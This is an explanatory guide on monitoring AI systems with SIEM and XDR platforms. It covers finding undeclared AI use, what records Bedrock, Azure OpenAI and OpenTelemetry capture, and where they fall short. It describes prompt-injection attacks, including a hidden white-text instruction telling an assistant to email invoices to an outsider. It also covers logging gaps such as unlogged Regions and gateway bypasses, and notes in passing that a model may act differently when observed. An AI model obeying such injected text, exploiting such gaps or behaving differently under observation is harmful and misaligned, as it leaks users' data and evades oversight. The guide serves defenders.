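# Monitoring AI systems with SIEM and XDR platforms

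## What SIEM and XDR do, and what an AI system adds

Organisations use two main kinds of software to watch their computer systems for attacks. A security information and event management platform (SIEM) collects and stores logs from many sources, lets staff search them, and raises alerts. An extended detection and response platform (XDR) links signals from devices, networks, identities and cloud services, and can take action, such as isolating a machine. Vendors built both for ordinary systems such as laptops, servers, email and databases. Companies now also run chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous agents, which attackers have begun to target.

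The US security company CrowdStrike points out that "AI monitoring" can mean using AI to find attackers faster or watching the AI systems themselves. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also treats AI-enabled defence and the securing of AI system components as separate areas of work. Watching AI systems is the newer job, and it starts from the same platforms, records and staff that detect the use of a stolen password.

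### A stolen password, step by step

Suppose an attacker emails an employee in London a link to a fake sign-in page, and the employee enters their password. The next morning the employee signs in as usual. Forty minutes later the attacker signs in to the same account from Warsaw and starts copying files from the company's cloud storage. None of this needs malicious software, which is typical. CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its detections in 2025.

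Each step leaves a record. The email service logs the message. The identity service, which checks passwords for the company's applications, logs two successful sign-ins, each with a time, an account, a network address and a browser. The storage service logs every download. The employee's laptop records almost none of this, since the attacker works from another machine.

A SIEM collects these records and must convert them to a common format before anyone can compare them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of one product labelling a network address src_ip and another labelling it sourceAddress. Products may also record times in different time zones. If the identity service's clock were an hour ahead of the storage service's, the first downloads would appear to come before the sign-in that allowed them.

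The first way to catch the attacker is a detection rule, a written condition that raises an alert when records match it. Elastic, which makes SIEM software, publishes its rules, and *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in* (2026) fits this attack closely. (Entra ID is Microsoft's identity service.) Every 30 minutes, the rule searches the last 90 minutes for an account with successful sign-ins from regions at least 500 km apart and divides the distance by the time between them. It raises an alert if the speed is 800 km/h or more, roughly an airliner's cruising speed. London and Warsaw are about 1,450 km apart, so sign-ins forty minutes apart give 1,450 × 60 / 40 = 2,175 km/h, which triggers an alert.

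Two sign-ins 500 km apart trigger the rule only if they fall within 37.5 minutes of each other, and two sign-ins 90 minutes apart trigger it only if they are at least 1,200 km apart. The rule therefore misses an attacker who rents a server in the victim's own city. It also sometimes flags honest users, because a virtual private network (VPN) or a mobile carrier can make their traffic appear to come from a distant region.

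Other rules are cruder. *Microsoft 365 Mass download by a single user* (Songer, 2021) flags accounts that make more than 50 downloads in a minute. Someone who copies 40 files a minute would not trigger it, and would have 2,400 files after an hour.

Instead of a fixed number, a platform can use a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour that it compares new activity against. In Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, the number of downloads that triggers an alert depends on the user's past behaviour. The software needs seven days to establish a new user's pattern. For alerts about access to files with financial or network data, it needs 21 to 45 days for most users. Baselines can also cause false alarms, for example when a program that synchronises files with a backup resembles data theft. The Australian Cyber Security Centre stresses a worse problem. Building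 a baseline for a whole organisation takes at least several weeks, and if an intruder is already inside during that time, their activity becomes part of what counts as normal.

Neither alert is strong evidence alone, since the sign-in could be a VPN and the downloads could be a backup. Correlation makes them more convincing by joining records from different sources that concern the same user, machine, key or request. Here, both alerts concern the employee's account. Microsoft uses a very similar pair to explain the correlation engine in Sentinel, its SIEM. A suspicious sign-in falls short of a high-level threat, but one followed by a mass download from the same account strongly suggests that someone has taken over the account to steal data. Correlation can also combine weaker alerts. In a ransomware example from Microsoft, five alerts on one computer become one incident, although three are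 informational, one is low severity and one is medium.

The incident then goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reads the alerts and responds to them. David S, an architect at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *To SOC or not to SOC?* that such a team typically has analysts who sort alerts, engineers who maintain the tools and some management. David S adds that a simple service built wholly from a cloud provider's own components may not need a full SOC, because its operations staff can take responsibility for the alerts. Whoever handles the incident compares the browser, device and address with the employee's usual ones, and checks with the employee. The incident may turn out to be a real attack, a false positive, or something in between, such as an authorised security test. If it is an attack, the analyst suspends the account, resets the password and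 lists the copied files.

### Where the platforms overlap and differ

Either platform could have caught this attacker. The company's staff would have chosen the SIEM's sources and rules, while the XDR would have come with many of the links between email, identity and storage data built in. The two differ mainly in the range of systems they cover, how long they keep records and how they can respond to an alert.

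An XDR tends to cover mainly its vendor's own products. Microsoft says its Defender XDR correlates signals from the Microsoft security products a customer has licensed. It advertises more than 400 connectors for Sentinel, its SIEM, and a SIEM also accepts records in formats the customer defines. Microsoft keeps XDR data for 30 days by default. Sentinel can hold records for 90 days at no extra storage charge, and customers can pay to keep them fully searchable for up to two years, or in cheaper, slower storage for up to twelve years. An investigation into a password stolen months earlier may well need the SIEM's older records.

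An XDR is strongest at taking action. When Defender finds a malicious file on one laptop, it can remove that file from every mailbox and block it elsewhere without waiting for a person. A SIEM mostly raises alerts, and to act on them it needs a companion tool called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), which carries out steps that staff have written in advance.

The argument for such automation is speed. CrowdStrike reported that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move to another system after first gaining access, and the fastest took 27 seconds, while Elastic's travel rule runs only every half hour. But software can mistake ordinary work for an attack and cut off a service that people depend on, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations with a new SIEM or an inexperienced team.

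The products are also becoming less distinct. Microsoft has combined Sentinel and Defender XDR in one portal with one incident queue, and after 31 March 2027 Sentinel will work only there. The old difference in coverage still matters for AI systems, because a chatbot that a company wrote for itself is in no vendor's catalogue, and neither platform receives its records until someone sends them.

### The layers of an AI workload

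An AI workload is everything that runs to train, host or use an AI model. The bottom layer is a cluster of machines with graphics processors (GPUs) and the software that shares jobs among them. The next layer is the training data and the pipeline, the programs that collect the data, clean it and feed it to the model. Training produces files containing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without the owner's involvement. A company that rents its model from a provider doesn't hold these files, and its workload begins at the layer above them.

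That layer is the model service, which accepts prompts over a network, returns answers and usually charges by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. An application, such as a support chatbot, runs on top of it. Many applications use document retrieval, which searches the company's documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Text from a stranger's email can therefore end up beside the user's own words. The top layer is the agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools with limited human involvement. A tool call is the model's request to run a function, such as reading a file or sending an email. An agent has real permissions, so an attacker who hijacks it gains access to whatever it can reach.

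*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, attributes the large attack surface of AI systems to this number of parts combined with the variability of models and their users. Attackers have already used several of these parts. CrowdStrike reports that since April 2025 more than one group has exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, to steal credentials and install malware. The same year, someone published a fake version of a server that connects models to email, and it silently forwarded users' messages to the attacker.

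The main attacks fall on different layers.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Makes a model follow the attacker's instructions, either by typing them (direct) or by hiding them in a document, web page or email that the model reads (indirect) | Application, agent |
| Jailbreak | Words a prompt so that the model breaks its own safety rules | Model service, application |
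| Model hijacking, or LLMjacking | Uses stolen credentials to run prompts on someone else's paid model access | Model service |
| Running up the bill | Sends requests that are long or numerous enough to cost the owner a great deal or slow the service for others | Model service |
| Copying a model through its answers | Asks very many questions and trains an imitation on the replies | Model service |
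| Stealing model files | Copies the weights from storage or from a machine that runs the model | Model files |
| Poisoning data | Plants or alters training examples or stored documents so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants | Training data, retrieval |

### Why a log built for ordinary software can miss them

Several of these attacks resemble ones that SIEMs are already used to detect. Model hijacking can show up as a key used from a new network, running up the victim's bill as a jump in tokens, and the theft of model files as an unusually large copy from storage. The rules differ in detail from the one for the London employee, but they check the same kind of fact.

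Every record in the stolen password case described a valid request, but the place, the time and the number of files gave the attacker away. Indirect prompt injection can lack these clues. Suppose a supplier sends a contract with a line of white text on a white page that tells any AI assistant to email the reader's latest invoices to an outside address. An employee at the usual desk, at the usual hour, asks the company's assistant to summarise the contract. A typical log of that request records the user, the time, the model name, the number of tokens in and out and a success code, all of which fit the baseline. The log entry would be almost the same without the white text, because the log doesn't include the wording that makes the contract harmful.

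The mail system may record a message to an unfamiliar address, which gives the SOC a chance to notice it, but the message comes from an account that is authorized to send it. The other remedy is content capture, which means recording the prompts and responses themselves. This helps, but checking them against a list of forbidden phrases is not enough, because CrowdStrike has catalogued more than 180 prompt injection techniques and an attacker can reword any of them. CrowdStrike also says that most traditional security tools cannot see the exchange between users, models and agents. It sells a product for that gap, so its claim about "most" tools should be read with some caution, but the contract example shows why the claim holds for any tool that receives only metadata about a request.

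A second difficulty is that, according to Rao and colleagues, AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, and behaviour may vary subtly or even vastly under the same conditions. An analyst who replays a suspicious prompt and gets a harmless answer has therefore learned little about what the model did the first time. To find out, the analyst needs a record of the original response and any tool calls that followed.

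Some attacks are hard to detect because they are spread over many queries or take months to have an effect. Someone who copies a model by collecting its answers may never send a suspicious question, and only the whole series of questions reveals the purpose. Poisoned data may do nothing until the company trains a model on it months later, long after a system that keeps records for 30 days has deleted the record of who changed the file.

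Vendors have begun to bring the text of prompts into the older platforms. Microsoft's *Overview* of its AI threat protection describes a preview in which alerts about jailbreaks, data leakage, data poisoning and credential theft appear in the XDR portal, where the SOC can correlate them with other incidents. This correlation matters as much as the new alerts, because a strange prompt from an account that has just signed in from another continent deserves a quicker response than the same prompt from a curious colleague.

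### Security among the reasons to monitor

Companies monitor AI systems for other reasons as well. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers, and sorted the monitoring of deployed AI systems into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether it maintains consistent service across its infrastructure
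- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and its output is of high quality
- security: whether it is secure against attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to relevant laws, standards and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

SIEM and XDR belong to the fourth category. The categories overlap, as their creators acknowledge, and the same record often serves more than one of them. For example, the operations team may first notice a sudden rise in token use as a slow service or an unexpected invoice, then find that someone is using a stolen key. Rao and colleagues list logs scattered across distributed infrastructure as an obstacle to operational monitoring, but scattered logs hinder correlation just as much. The only barrier they list for security alone is that a model may behave differently when it is being observed.

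Proactive monitoring means that the SOC collects records, writes rules and searches for signs of attack before an alert or a complaint arrives. Collecting records early matters most, because staff can write a better rule after an attack and run it over old logs, but they cannot recover a prompt that no system kept. The search for signs of attack is called threat hunting. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Best practices for setting up a SOC* describes it as combining historical data with intelligence about attackers to detect early signs that might otherwise go unnoticed. For an AI workload, a hunter might list every key that called a model for the first time this month, or every agent that used a tool it had never used before, and then find out why.

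Hunting also tests the monitoring. A failed query often returns nothing, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that staff can mistake this for good news. As a simple check, David S recommends feeding a marked dummy record into the logs at the source and raising an alert if it does not reach the other end within a set time.

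## Finding the AI systems and deciding what to watch for

A SIEM or XDR platform can't raise an alert about a system that sends it no records, so monitoring starts with a list of the company's AI systems. Asking project teams and the purchasing department produces a first version, but it leaves out whatever nobody thought to mention, such as a chatbot an employee uses through a personal account or a coding agent a developer installed last week. Security staff often call this shadow AI. The draft Megas and colleagues wrote for NIST includes a harder case, AI built into software the company has bought. Vendors increasingly add AI to existing products, and customers can't always tell which ones contain it.

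Managers at a hypothetical freight company with 900 employees know of two AI systems: a support chatbot on the website and a GPU cluster that trains a demand-forecasting model. The security team wants to know what other AI systems are running.

### Where undeclared systems leave traces

The cloud bill is the quickest place to look. It lists charges by service and account, so a rented model or GPU machine usually has its own line even if the team that started it told nobody. But the bill can lag by a day or so, and it doesn't identify the application or its owner, so a GPU charge could be for a language model or video rendering. Free services and anything an employee pays for personally don't appear on it, so expense claims are worth searching too.

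Control-plane logs show which account switched on a model, opened an address where programs can reach it, or issued an access key, and when. But if the company keeps one year of logs, a model deployed two years ago will not appear, so the team should also get a list from the cloud platform of everything that exists now. Both methods miss a developer who downloads an open model onto a virtual machine the company already rents, because nothing changes in the cloud account.

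A lot of AI use never touches the company's cloud accounts, and network records are better for finding it. Before a laptop can reach a website, it asks a DNS server to translate the site's name into a network address, and the company can log these requests. A web proxy, a relay that browser traffic passes through, can also log the user and the amount of data sent. By comparing both logs with a list of known AI services, the team learns which devices contact which chatbots. A DNS entry shows only that a device looked up a name, so it doesn't prove that anyone typed anything. The device also stores the answer for a while, which makes the number of lookups a poor measure of use. Company and personal accounts at the same chatbot often share a web address, so the team can't tell them apart by name.

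The company's network logs don't record phones on a mobile network, or laptops that connect from home without the company's VPN or security software. Some browsers encrypt their DNS requests and send them to an outside server, so those requests don't appear in the company's DNS logs. The logs also don't reveal an AI assistant built into an accounting package, because the laptop contacts the same address as before and the vendor's servers call the model.

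The XDR's sensor on each laptop can list installed programs, running processes and, in many products, browser extensions. This finds desktop assistants, coding agents and programs that run a model on the laptop itself, which may need no network connection once the model is downloaded. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, listens on port 11434 by default, so the team can search for that port. An extension's permissions matter more than its name, because one that can read every page could pass a customer's file to a model even if its maker sells it as a grammar checker. The sensor's list leaves out contractors' own laptops and may miss a tool that runs as a script in a developer's folder.

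Security teams can find programs that call a model without a browser by looking for their access keys. A model provider's administration page lists the keys on the company's account, and scanning software can search source code for text in the format of a key. The team will find a key from a developer's personal account only if it appears in that code. The identity service records each time an employee allows an outside application to read their mailbox or calendar, and teams often find note-taking meeting assistants this way. The record gives the application's name and permissions but not whether it uses AI, so someone has to look that up. These records don't show employees pasting text into a chatbot, because doing so grants no permission.

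The freight company finds a third system by joining these sources. DNS records show eleven laptops looking up the address that programs use to call a model provider, not the provider's chatbot website. The proxy log gives the users' names, and all eleven are developers. The XDR lists the same coding agent on nine of the laptops, and on the other two it runs as an add-on to the code editor. The company's account with the provider has no keys for any of them, but expense claims show that the developers pay for personal subscriptions, which would not appear on the cloud bill.

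Megas and colleagues say that inventories should include AI models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions. Their advice is for AI that defenders use, but it applies equally to a support chatbot. The report from a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, also stresses records of supporting infrastructure and third-party dependencies. For the SOC, the most useful additions to each entry are the system's owner, the date it was last seen running, and which of its records reach the SIEM. The list goes out of date quickly, so the searches should run on a schedule, with an alert when a new AI service or key appears.

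### Who can see what

How closely a company can watch an AI system it has found depends on who runs the model and who holds the account.

| Deployment | Records the customer can obtain | What only the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the company's own machines | Machine and GPU activity, access to the model files, every request, and prompts and responses if the model service stores them | Nothing about its use; the developer of a downloaded model may keep the details of its training private |
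| Model rented through a cloud provider | Control-plane changes, bills, facts about each request, and prompts and responses if the customer turns on content capture | The machines that run the model, access to its weights, and the provider's own abuse checks unless it shares the results |
| AI feature inside bought software | Sign-ins, changes by administrators, and any activity log the vendor exports | The full prompt that the vendor's software assembles, the documents it retrieves, and often the model behind it |
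| Chatbot used through a personal account | DNS and proxy entries, programs and extensions on company devices, and typed text only if the company inspects browser content | The conversation history, the account's sign-ins, and all use from private devices |

The first row describes what is possible, and a company that runs its own model has to build most of that logging itself. A customer that rents a model can log its own side of every exchange, which is enough to spot a stolen key or a strange prompt, but it cannot check whether someone has broken into the provider.

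Bought software leaves a larger gap. When an employee clicks "summarise", the vendor's program adds its own instructions, fetches some documents and calls a model, but the customer may see only the click. Megas and colleagues give monitoring outside providers their highest priority, but add that the methods remain the same for AI. That holds for sign-ins and administrator changes, but ordinary supplier monitoring wasn't designed to capture the full prompt that the vendor's program assembles. The customer has most influence before it signs the contract, when it can ask whether the vendor exports prompts and tool calls and how soon the vendor reports incidents. Participants at NIST's May workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendor responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov.

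When an employee uses a personal chatbot account, the company is not the provider's customer. If an attacker steals the password and reads months of pasted contracts, the company gets no alert and has no account through which to request the records. Paying for a company account makes it the customer, and business versions of chatbots usually include central sign-in and some activity logging. Blocking the chatbot's website is less effective because staff can switch to their phones.

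### Turning the list into priorities

Two public resources help a team decide which attacks to look for. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that also includes real cases and countermeasures. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer systems, ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's aim, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes shorter lists of ten risks each. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first. The list also includes excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom or permissions than its task needs, and unbounded consumption, which includes usage that drives up the operator's bill. Other OWASP lists cover machine learning in general and agents.

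An OWASP list is short enough to go through with a system's developers in one meeting. ATLAS is better for choosing records, because it breaks an attack into steps and each step may leave a trace. Neither gives the likelihood or cost of an attack at a particular company. Both can also lag behind research. Megas and colleagues recommend both, but warn that new jailbreak and prompt injection techniques are more likely to appear in AI journals than in other sources of security information.

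The freight company's team first rules out attacks that don't apply. The company rents the chatbot's model, so nobody can steal the weights from it. The forecasting model on the cluster takes only numbers as input, so prompt injection doesn't apply to it. For each remaining attack, the team asks how much damage it could do given what the system can reach, and which record would show it first.

**The support chatbot** answers questions about deliveries by searching the order database with an account that can read every customer's orders. The most damaging attack is a prompt injection that makes it reveal other customers' shipments and addresses. The attacker's message is the earliest trace, but someone would have to recognise it as an attack. The database lookup is the first clear evidence, because it shows a visitor signed in as customer 1041 receiving an order that belongs to customer 2210.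 The company doesn't record these lookups. The cloud provider logs each call to the model, but the chatbot's own code logs only errors.

**The coding agent** reads code from outside the company and runs commands on developers' laptops, which hold keys to the company's cloud systems. In the worst case, hidden instructions in a downloaded software package make the agent send those keys to a stranger. The first record would be the agent's tool call to open the file with the keys. The agent logs this call on the laptop, and nobody collects the log. The XDR records the commands that the agent launches and would probably catch one that uploads the keys. But it may record nothing when the agent opens the file with a built-in function, because that starts no new process.

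**The GPU cluster.** In the most damaging attack, an intruder submits a job that can read everything a training job can, including the customers' contract prices in the training data. The first record of this attack is an entry in the job scheduler's log with an unfamiliar account or network address. The scheduler writes the entry to a local disk and overwrites it after a week, and the SIEM never receives it. GPU use would give little warning, since training already keeps the machines busy.

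The team starts with the chatbot, because anyone on the internet can attack it and its developers only need to log two customer numbers with each lookup. Next, the team forwards the scheduler's log, because it already exists. The coding agent could do the most harm but takes the longest to fix, because the company must first move the developers from personal subscriptions to accounts it controls. Until then, the team writes a detection rule for the uploads visible to the XDR. Measuring how much of the list such rules cover is part of testing.

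### What NIST's draft recommends, and its status

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide that sorts security work into functions, including Identify and Detect. The draft Cyber AI Profile goes through the framework's desired outcomes and explains what AI changes. It proposes a priority for each outcome in protecting AI systems, where 1 means high, 2 moderate and 3 "foundational", which it distinguishes from low.

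Under Identify, the inventory of software and systems gets a 2. Megas and colleagues give a 1 to an inventory of data that records where each dataset came from, because an unexplained change could be a sign of poisoning. They also give a 1 to a map of network traffic that distinguishes between traffic from people inside the company, from ordinary automated programs, from AI tools, and from outside. They recommend tracking traffic to dataset sources and to model registries, the sites from which teams download models, to help detect supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with something the company obtains from outside.

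Under Detect, the draft gives a priority of 1 to monitoring AI systems while they run. It calls new monitoring of the actions that AI takes "needed", but says only that companies "may" monitor inputs and outputs. It gives a priority of 2 to watching how staff use AI tools, inside and outside the company, for signs that they are sharing sensitive data. Logging AI traffic separately, so that an investigator can tell whether a person or an AI system started an event, also gets a 2. Separate logs would help the freight company a great deal, but they are hard to produce while its coding agent works on the developer's laptop and under the developer's name. They become practical once each AI system has its own identity and credentials, which the draft also gives a priority of 1.

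NIST may remove these priority numbers. It received more than 1,400 comments on the December 2025 draft, and many reviewers found the priority levels unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, favors removing them because priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, for example, and could soon go out of date. A company that uses the draft now should therefore write down its own reasons for what it monitors first.

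Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that Victoria Pillitteri, a NIST manager, expected the Cyber AI Profile "sometime this summer". A summary of a January workshop came out that summer, but in mid-November the project's page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft. The page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The roadmap in NIST's April slides, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), includes an initial public draft, and possibly a second one, before the final version.

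## Collecting the right records from each layer

Nobody at the freight company had noticed that the records the team now wants in the SIEM were missing, because the systems run as well without them. Cloud services can produce most of the records a SOC needs, but they don't produce many of the useful ones until the customer turns them on.

### Machines, jobs and files

Most GPU machines can report each processor's load, memory use and power draw, and operations teams often collect these figures already. Security teams can use them to spot an intruder who mines cryptocurrency or runs their own model on idle hardware. On the freight company's busy cluster, the team has to compare the figures with the scheduler's list of jobs. A GPU at 95% load with no job assigned to it suggests that someone has started a program outside the scheduler.

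A scheduler's log usually shows who submitted a job and when. On many clusters, Kubernetes manages the jobs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Kubernetes can keep an audit log of requests to start a container, read a stored password or open a command line inside a running container, all of which an intruder might do. But it writes no audit log until an administrator supplies a policy that lists what to record.

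Containers also write output such as progress messages and errors. By default, Kubernetes starts a new output file at about 10 MB and keeps five per container, so a training job that prints a lot can erase evidence of an intrusion within hours. Deleting the container also deletes these files, and an intruder may do this on purpose. A small program on each machine can avoid both problems by forwarding the output as it appears.

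An attacker has to read a model's files to steal it, and usually has to write files to poison its training data. AWS CloudTrail records activity in a customer's account, separating management events, such as a change of permissions, from data events, such as reading a stored file. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that data events are often so numerous that CloudTrail doesn't log them by default, and that logging them costs extra. With the default settings, CloudTrail would record someone changing the permissions on the storage that holds a company's model, but not the same person then downloading the model.

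AWS lets customers turn on file events for chosen storage buckets, so a team can pay to log only the buckets that hold model weights and training data. Normally only the machines that serve the model load its weights, so the SOC should look into any other read. Every training job reads the training data, so those reads are little help in spotting an attack, but writes are rare and could mean poisoning. On the company's own machines, the Linux audit system can record who reads and writes files in any folder that an administrator has told it to watch.

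### The model service

Amazon Bedrock and Azure OpenAI, which rent models to companies, differ in what they record by default. An endpoint is a network address that programs send requests to, and a Region is a geographic group of data centres.

| Record | Amazon Bedrock | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, such as requests and tokens over time | On | On |
| Changes to settings and permissions | On | On |
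| Each model call, without its text | On for one endpoint, off for another | Off until the customer creates a diagnostic setting |
| Text of prompts and responses | Off, with a separate setting in each Region | Absent from the service's own logs, so the customer needs a gateway |

Bedrock's older endpoint, `bedrock-runtime`, logs the most by default. AWS counts ordinary model calls there as management events, so CloudTrail records the caller, access key ID, network address, client software and model without any setup. These records are enough to notice a stolen key in use from an unfamiliar network. If the model streams its answer, CloudTrail adds a second event with the token counts when the stream ends. Counting both events as calls overstates the traffic, and only the `eventType` field distinguishes them.

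The `bedrock-mantle` endpoint offers many of the same models, but AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classes model calls there as data events, which are off by default. These events also have a different source name, so even after a customer turns them on, a detection rule that filters on `bedrock.amazonaws.com` won't match them. A developer who moves an application to this endpoint could therefore unintentionally remove it from the SOC's view. The endpoint does log some useful control-plane events by default. When someone starts a fine-tuning job, which trains an existing model further, the event includes the name of the training file. Months later, an investigator could use that name to trace a model's misbehavior to the data that caused it.

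None of these events contains the prompt. Bedrock can record it through model invocation logging, which AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes as disabled by default. The customer turns it on separately in each Region, and it covers only `bedrock-runtime`. Each record holds the caller's identity, the model, the token counts, and the full request and response, up to 100 KB each. Larger requests and responses go to a storage bucket as separate files, so the customer also has to name a bucket. The bucket is worth setting up because a very long document is a good place to hide an instruction.

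The invocation record contains the prompt and response text and the caller's identity, but the network address and access key appear only in CloudTrail. The SIEM can join the two records by their shared request identifier. Invocation logging is set separately for each Region, so an attacker with stolen credentials can leave no invocation record by calling a model in a Region where the company runs nothing and has never turned on logging. The team can close this gap by enabling logging in every Region or blocking the Regions it doesn't use.

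Microsoft automatically collects usage totals for its Azure OpenAI service, but its guide *Monitor Azure OpenAI* says that detailed logs aren't stored until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, which selects the log categories and a destination. If someone steals a key from a company that hasn't created this setting, the company can see its usage rise but has no record of the individual requests.

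A diagnostic setting can also be incomplete. In an example from the security vendor Trend Micro, an account has the Audit category on but the RequestResponse and AzureOpenAIRequestUsage categories off. A check that only confirms diagnostic logging is on would miss the gap. Even with every category on, the default logs leave out inputs and outputs, according to Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration*. To capture those, the customer has to set up Azure's API Management service as a gateway in front of the model.

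### Filters, retrieved documents and tool calls

A prompt filter is a classifier that inspects prompts or responses for attacks and can block or report them. Its verdicts show which jailbreaks and injections it recognises and who keeps trying them. Bedrock calls its filters guardrails, and CloudTrail treats their verdicts as data events, so it doesn't log them by default either. In AWS's example event, one guardrail blocks violent content with high confidence and another blocks an email address. The record gives the type of problem, the confidence and the action taken.

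If several guardrails check the same prompt, the event lists their verdicts in no fixed order and doesn't identify which guardrail produced each one. An analyst at a company that runs a strict experimental filter beside an established one therefore can't tell from the event which filter raised the alarm. AWS refers customers to the guardrail's own trace for that information.

Retrieval logs record which documents an application added to a prompt. Bedrock's document searches are also data events. If the supplier's contract with the hidden white text sat in a shared document store, a retrieval log would let the SOC find every employee whose question pulled it into a prompt, which no other record shows directly. The log should include the file's version number or fingerprint, because the attacker may later replace the document with a clean copy.

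Records of tool calls matter most when a model has real permissions. Bedrock can host agents itself, and CloudTrail logs calls to them only as data events. When the agent runs in the customer's own code, the model's response contains its request to run a tool, but only the application has a record of whether the tool ran and under whose permissions. The application usually sends the tool's result back to the model in its next request, so invocation logging often captures the result too. It misses anything the application cut from the result, and any action the tool took that isn't in the result.

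### Where to put the sensor

A sensor in the application's code can write a record each time the program calls a model, searches documents or runs a tool. This gives the fullest account, because the signed-in user, the retrieved documents and the tool's result all pass through the application, but it also takes the most work. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets standards for telemetry, the records that systems send out about their activity. According to its *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), engineers have to find places in each framework to attach a sensor, translate the framework's operations into standard names, test the result and update it as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

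Programs without a sensor leave no record, and installed sensors can fail without anyone noticing. Operations teams often keep only a sample of their records to save money. If they keep one request in twenty, the record of a single successful injection has a 95% chance of being discarded.

Two sources give different names for the variable that controls content capture. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, calls it `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT` and gives its default as `NO_CONTENT`. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, which describes the situation in May 2026, calls it `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`. If a team sets one name and its software library reads the other, the application will probably run normally but record no prompts.

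A gateway relays all model traffic, so it can record calls even from programs that have no logging of their own. The data company Snowflake offers one in public preview. The company's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* says the gateway automatically logs any model or tool call that passes through it, including calls from notebooks and one-off scripts. For tool calls, it also records the identity used and whether the call succeeded, failed or broke a policy.

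A gateway records only the requests that pass through it. A developer who puts a provider's key and address directly into a script bypasses it, and so does an agent that reads a local file with a built-in function. To prevent scripts from bypassing the gateway, the company can keep provider keys only on the gateway and block direct connections from its network to the provider. If the gateway forwards every request under one key, the provider's log becomes less useful because it no longer shows which application sent each request.

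An XDR sensor on a machine records processes, files and network connections without needing support from the application. On Linux, many such sensors use eBPF, a feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. OpenTelemetry released version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool in 2026. A machine sensor is the best of the four for noticing that an agent launched a strange program or that someone copied a model file to a USB stick. Programs encrypt their prompts before sending them, so the sensor typically records a connection to a model provider but little about what was in it. It also can't monitor an agent that runs on the provider's computers. Mistakes can leave other gaps, such as when new GPU machines are built from an old disk image that lacks the sensor, or when an engineer excludes the training folder because scanning slowed the jobs down.

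The provider's own log covers every call made with the company's account, from any machine, which makes it the best place to catch a stolen key. A hijacked application can't alter it unless its credentials let it change the logging settings. Providers are starting to offer more detail. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, launched a public beta in October that sends records of model calls and of agents on its platform to customers' monitoring tools. The provider still can't identify the person using a chatbot if every request arrives under the chatbot's identity. As the Bedrock defaults show, calls through a second endpoint, Region or account can also go unlogged.

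The freight company needs a different mix of sources for each system. The chatbot's developers add a sensor to its code, since only the code has both the signed-in customer and the order. The provider's log covers theft of the chatbot's key. For the coding agent, a gateway would record the text and the XDR would record the commands. The cluster needs sensors on its machines and the forwarded scheduler log.

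Comparing counts from two sensors can also reveal missing records. If the provider logged 12,000 calls in a day and the gateway logged 11,400, about 600 calls may have bypassed the gateway. The comparison must account for Bedrock's second event for streamed answers. A sensor in the application can also give a lower count when no calls have bypassed the gateway. Holloran explains that its record should cover a whole operation, including automatic retries, while the provider may log each attempt.

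### The common formats in late 2026

A shared format would remove much of the work the SIEM does to convert these records. Four formats now exist for describing AI activity, but none is fully settled.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the most detailed. Their basic unit is the span, a timed record of one step, such as a model call, a document search or a tool call. The spans from one request share a trace identifier and together form a trace. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the operation and the provider on every model-call span, and recommends the response's model name and the token counts. Prompts, responses, tool arguments, tool results and the list of retrieved documents are opt-in. The project recommends that production systems store the text separately, with a reference to it on the span, so that a company can restrict who reads it.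 *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's identifier, name and version.

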